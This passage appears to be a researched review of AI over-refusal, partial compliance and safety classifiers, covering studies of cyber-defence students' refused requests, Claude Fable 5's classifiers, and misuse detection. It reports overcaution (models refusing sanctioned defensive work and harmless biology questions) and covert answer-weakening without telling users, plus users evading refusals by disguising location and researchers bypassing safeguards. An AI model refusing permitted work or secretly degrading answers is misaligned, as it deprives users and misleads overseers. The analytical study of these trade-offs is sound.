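Reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules, and found the new method's answers more helpful. In the controlled pair of models, they found the new method's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They judged 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. However, the reviewers weren't specialists in every subject, so they may not have recognised some dangerous details.

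### When general answers are still unsafe

Later work questions whether a general answer is always a safe one. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They tested 20 models, sorted the answers to the dual-use prompts by type, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was safe.

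| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General information on the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

The small remainder were refusals. General answers were judged unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. They recommend that models turn an ambiguous request into a safer task and help with that in detail.

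The table can't show that the type of answer caused the difference, because models chose how to answer each prompt and may have given general answers mostly to the riskiest ones. The judge also introduces error. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from human annotators' by an average of 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, while the annotators differed from one another by 0.56.

Wording also affected safety. In 53% of the paraphrase sets, a model's answers to all five versions were safe, in 21% they were all unsafe, and in 25% they were mixed. Most of these models can answer the same prompt differently between attempts, so some of the mixed results would probably have appeared without any rewording.

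To find out why answers went wrong, the researchers showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how it should respond. Some models replied that no limits were needed. GPT-5.4 more often replied that it should limit its answer or refuse, although its original answer had gone too far.

### How people receive partial answers

Users may prefer a partial answer to a refusal even if it tells them little. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Each participant rated eight pairs, playing someone with a harmless motive in four and someone with a harmful motive in the other four. They saw five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, partial compliance and a full answer.

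Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Of the other four response types, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Ratings depended much more on whether the reply matched participants' expectations than on their motive. They measure how participants felt about a reply, so a high rating doesn't mean the reply was useful or safe.

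The researchers define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that the model is holding anything back. OpenAI's training, by contrast, rewards models for being open about a refusal. Honest users might take a deliberately vague reply for everything the model knows and stop looking, and researchers who check for refusal phrases would count it as full compliance.

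Zheng and colleagues also found that nine models of the time rarely gave this kind of reply. Five reward models and GPT-4o acting as a judge often ranked such replies last, so training on similar scores would discourage them. All the participants were in the United States and rated a single prewritten reply to each request. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles, and a person pretending to have a harmful motive may react differently from someone who has one.

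## Observations of models in use

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single requests from students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where each team has to keep live computer systems running while professional attackers try to break in. The students needed the answers, unlike Zheng and colleagues' participants, who only pretended to want the ones they rated. Every request came from a sanctioned defensive exercise, so nearly every refusal was probably an over-refusal.

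### Requests from a cyber defence competition

The students' requests went to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The models refused 291 requests in total, or 12.2%, with rates of 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. Campbell and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, then compared requests with and without any of 11 words common in computer security, such as "shell" (a program that runs typed commands). They also compared requests with and without statements of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition.

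| Requests | Refused | Compared with | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a security word | 30.5% | Without one | 11.2% |
| With a stated authorisation | 21.8% | Without one | 11.6% |
| With both | 50.0% | With a security word only | 28.7% |
| With a stated authorisation | 21.8% | The same requests with the statement removed | 13.7% |

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests in the first comparison as semantically equivalent, but they did not match the requests with each other. They compared every request containing one of the words with all the others, so the 19-point difference may partly reflect differences in the tasks rather than the wording.

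The groups were also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 118 requests containing a security word, of which the models refused 36. About 10 of those 118 also stated an authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate for that group probably represents 5 refusals.

The method of counting refusals may have widened the gap. Campbell and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases, including warnings that something could be misused. A model that answered in full but added such a warning would count as refusing, and replies about attack tools probably contain more of these warnings. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand. The search counted 50% of them as refusals and the researchers counted 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80% of the replies. This implies about 35 of the 100 replies the search flagged were not refusals.

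Only the last comparison in the table uses the same requests twice. A language model rewrote the requests to remove the claim of authorisation but keep the technical content, and refusals fell by 8 points, or roughly ten requests. Campbell and colleagues say they rephrased refused prompts, but they report no control in which the models received the originals again. Still, the result is in the same direction as the earlier experiments, in which reassuring words didn't lower refusal and sometimes raised it.

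Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may lead the model to see a request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. They regard either as a failure, since real security work depends on explicit permission. But a model can't check such a claim, so it is reasonable to give it little weight, though harder to defend treating it as a reason for suspicion.

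### Why keywords predicted refusal poorly

Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, using different kinds of information about each request. They scored each program by its AUC, which here measures how well the program ranked refused requests above answered ones.

The best single source of information was the prompt's embedding, which alone gave an AUC of 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Security words and authorisation statements gave an AUC of 0.572, not much better than guessing.

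Most of the weakness of the keywords follows from how rare they were. If 36 of the 291 refused requests contained a security word, so did about 82 of the 2,099 answered ones. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUC is

AUC = 0.5 + (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with it) / 2

The score here is 0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2, or about 0.54. The words can't help rank the other 255 refusals, which contained none of them. The score can therefore be low even if wording had a large effect on the few requests that did contain the words.

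An embedding carries information about every request, including its subject, its style and much of its vocabulary. The embedding's high score shows that refusals followed patterns in the content of the requests, and that a list of 11 words missed most of those patterns. Campbell and colleagues propose that the models learned a region of meaning close to harm, and that legitimate defensive work falls into it. They support this by showing that refused requests clustered together. Of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. Their explanation is plausible, but students who sent nearly the same request several times would also produce clusters, and an embedding can't separate the effect of a subject from that of the words used to discuss it.

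The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and none about analysing logs. Task types with high refusal rates probably made up few of the requests, since task type predicted refusal no better than the keywords did (AUC 0.569).

### The classifiers around Claude Fable 5

By 2026 the three models in the competition study were old, and refusals written by the model were no longer the main obstacle for many security and biology users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this was far better for the user than a refusal. It accepted a wide safety margin to release the model sooner,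 and reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

Some specialists, however, could barely use the model. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, told Mint for *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* that Fable rejected every message, even "hello". He suspected that earlier conversations about biology were the cause.

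This explanation fits Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. According to the page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of past conversations, files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. A scientist in this position could reword the latest message repeatedly without removing the cause. The same harmless sentence may also get different responses in two people's accounts, which is a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from a user's latest message alone.

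The same page advises users to edit a flagged message and try again. But Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests, even when the model hasn't begun to answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This raises the cost of finding an acceptable wording by trial and error, both for attackers and for scientists whose harmless questions were flagged by mistake.

Complaints resumed when the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic had withdrawn it for more than two weeks because of a US export control order. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), users posted screenshots of flagged questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and unanswered problems in cancer research. The notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". The screenshots show that such errors happened, but not how often, because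 people rarely post ordinary answers.

A fourth safeguard drew a different complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card described how the model would weaken its answers about advanced AI development without telling users. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. Understanding AI reports that within days Anthropic agreed to send these requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

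The hidden version would have misled researchers as well, who might have blamed a weakened answer on the wording of the question. Visible switching avoids this only if researchers check which model replied. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days.

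### What later releases changed

Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers three times.

| Date | Change | Reduction that Anthropic reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2026 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks than at launch |
| September 2026, with Fable 5.1 | More precise cybersecurity classifiers, and permission to look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
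| November 2026, with Fable 5.2 | Further revision | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If these cuts can be multiplied together, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests and about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different products and periods.

A fall in blocks can mean that a classifier makes fewer mistakes or that its owner has decided to allow more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% reduction as a fall in false positives, but attributes part of it to letting the model search for vulnerabilities. The earlier classifier blocked that work because the policy covered it, so this part of the reduction reflects a change in policy more than a more accurate classifier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting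 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers the newest safeguards as robust as the previous ones. Tests can support that claim, but the number of blocks can't, because a classifier that missed more harmful requests would also block less.

Fable 5.2 still passes professionals' requests about penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to Opus 4.8 and most biology research to Opus 5. Newer and more capable models can be less likely to answer the same question themselves. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has a narrower set of safeguards than Fable and answers dual-use biology questions that Fable may not. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's, and it passes such questions to Opus 5.

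Anthropic also offers a version of each Fable model under the name Mythos, with looser safeguards for approved users. Since the two share one underlying model, the difference between their scores is an estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance on ordinary test tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a scientific counterpart in November, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for that test in September. These figures don't measure the effect on virologists, whose work the classifiers redirect much more often than these tasks.

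### Dangerous answers and a blocked investigation

In 2026, Digital Trends summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation into ChatGPT, which found that hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model, apparently in summer 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism examined some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges.

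The same investigation reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives had been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

Neither account compares matched requests, so they provide little evidence about the effect of wording. The experts in the ChatGPT conversations judged accuracy, and an accurate answer adds little danger if the reader could have found it in a library. The reports do show that real people encounter both errors.

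Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, a networking company, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. Cisco's researchers had bypassed the safeguards of several major chatbots within five conversational turns.

### Evidence from accounts

No wording can prove that a security test is authorised, so a company has to look for other evidence, such as who holds the account, where they connect from and what else they have asked.

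Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes examples of such rewording among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, five of the cases concerned biological research that could have supported weapons development, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Even with evidence of this concealment, Anthropic could not tell whether their intentions were benign.

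*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one of the cases, in which a classifier flagged a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The user was affiliated with a military research institute and, after Claude refused, disguised their location to use less restricted models. The classifier flagged the first request based on its text, but the affiliation and concealment, found in account information, made the case worth investigating.

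Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said that people seeking help with a weapon rarely ask for one openly. They ask for specialised help a piece at a time, and each piece may be ordinary in vaccine research. This limits how much it would help to interpret individual requests more accurately.

Concealment can be a sign of misuse, but honest users may have reasons for it too. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might disguise their location only to get access. Measures short of a ban therefore have some value. Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older models, which reduced the possible harm without requiring certainty about the user. It also shared its findings with government authorities.

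### Verified access

Verified access requires people to establish some trust before they start work, whereas account monitoring is used to find reasons to distrust them. In September 2026 Anthropic described two verified access programs for Mythos. The Cyber Verification Program serves teams doing defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, serves professional researchers in biology and medicine. Each program loosens safeguards only in its own field.

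In June, Anthropic gave access to Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. On 27 August, Anthropic said in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) that biology and chemistry researchers were still mostly restricted to Opus models and that the first participants had joined an access programme. By November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it had expanded both programmes, and organisations could apply for access to the newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also lists Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models with advanced cybersecurity functions open to approved teams.

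The programmes address the problem in the competition study more directly than any change to the wording. An organiser could register the teams in advance and vouch for them, so that the model could answer a bluntly worded question without having to weigh a student's claim. The programmes accept organisations, and it is less clear who would vouch for an independent researcher or a small clinic.

Verifying users doesn't show what they will do next. The user in the grant application case, for example, belonged to a real research institute. Approved users are therefore still monitored. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some approved security customers can keep an existing exemption. A newer arrangement will store the data on the customer's own systems and run automated checks there, which addresses some privacy objections to stateful monitors.

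Another option is to control how people use a model. Businesses outside the security programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. Customers get much of the model's ability but can't ask it whatever they like, so the wording of requests matters much less.

### The misuse that nobody counts

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies whose safeguards are in question. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters interview, notes that Anthropic's findings about biological misuse met some scepticism. Outsiders can't easily resolve these doubts because Anthropic, fearing harm to legitimate research, did not name the scientists or their institutions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the five cases, points out that no law required Anthropic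 to act.

The published cases also include only people whom the company noticed and chose to write about. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that all of them involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, apart from one distillation case. The stricter safeguards on Fable and Mythos might have deterred misuse, but Fable came out in June and was available for less than three months of the period. The list would also omit misuse worded too blandly to attract attention, whichever model it involved.

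A larger dataset also leaves out undetected misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If its checks catch 80% of such accounts, it missed about 208. If they catch 20%, it missed about 3,328. The number of bans is equally consistent with both rates, and a rise in bans the next year could reflect more misuse or better detection.

A standard method that ecologists use to count animals can also estimate what a search has missed. Suppose an automated filter finds 100 misused accounts, human investigators working separately find 60, and 30 accounts appear on both lists. The investigators' 60 accounts serve as a sample, and the filter caught half of them. If it catches half of all misused accounts, there are about 200 in total. The two lists together contain 130, so both searches missed about 70.

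Anthropic found its 832 accounts through both automated safeguards and investigations, so it could in principle estimate unseen misuse from the overlap between the two lists. This method assumes that the two searches miss accounts independently. If both depend on alarming words, or if the investigators mostly follow up automated flags, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Planting test accounts with known behaviour would avoid that assumption, but the testers would have to write as blandly as the people they were imitating.
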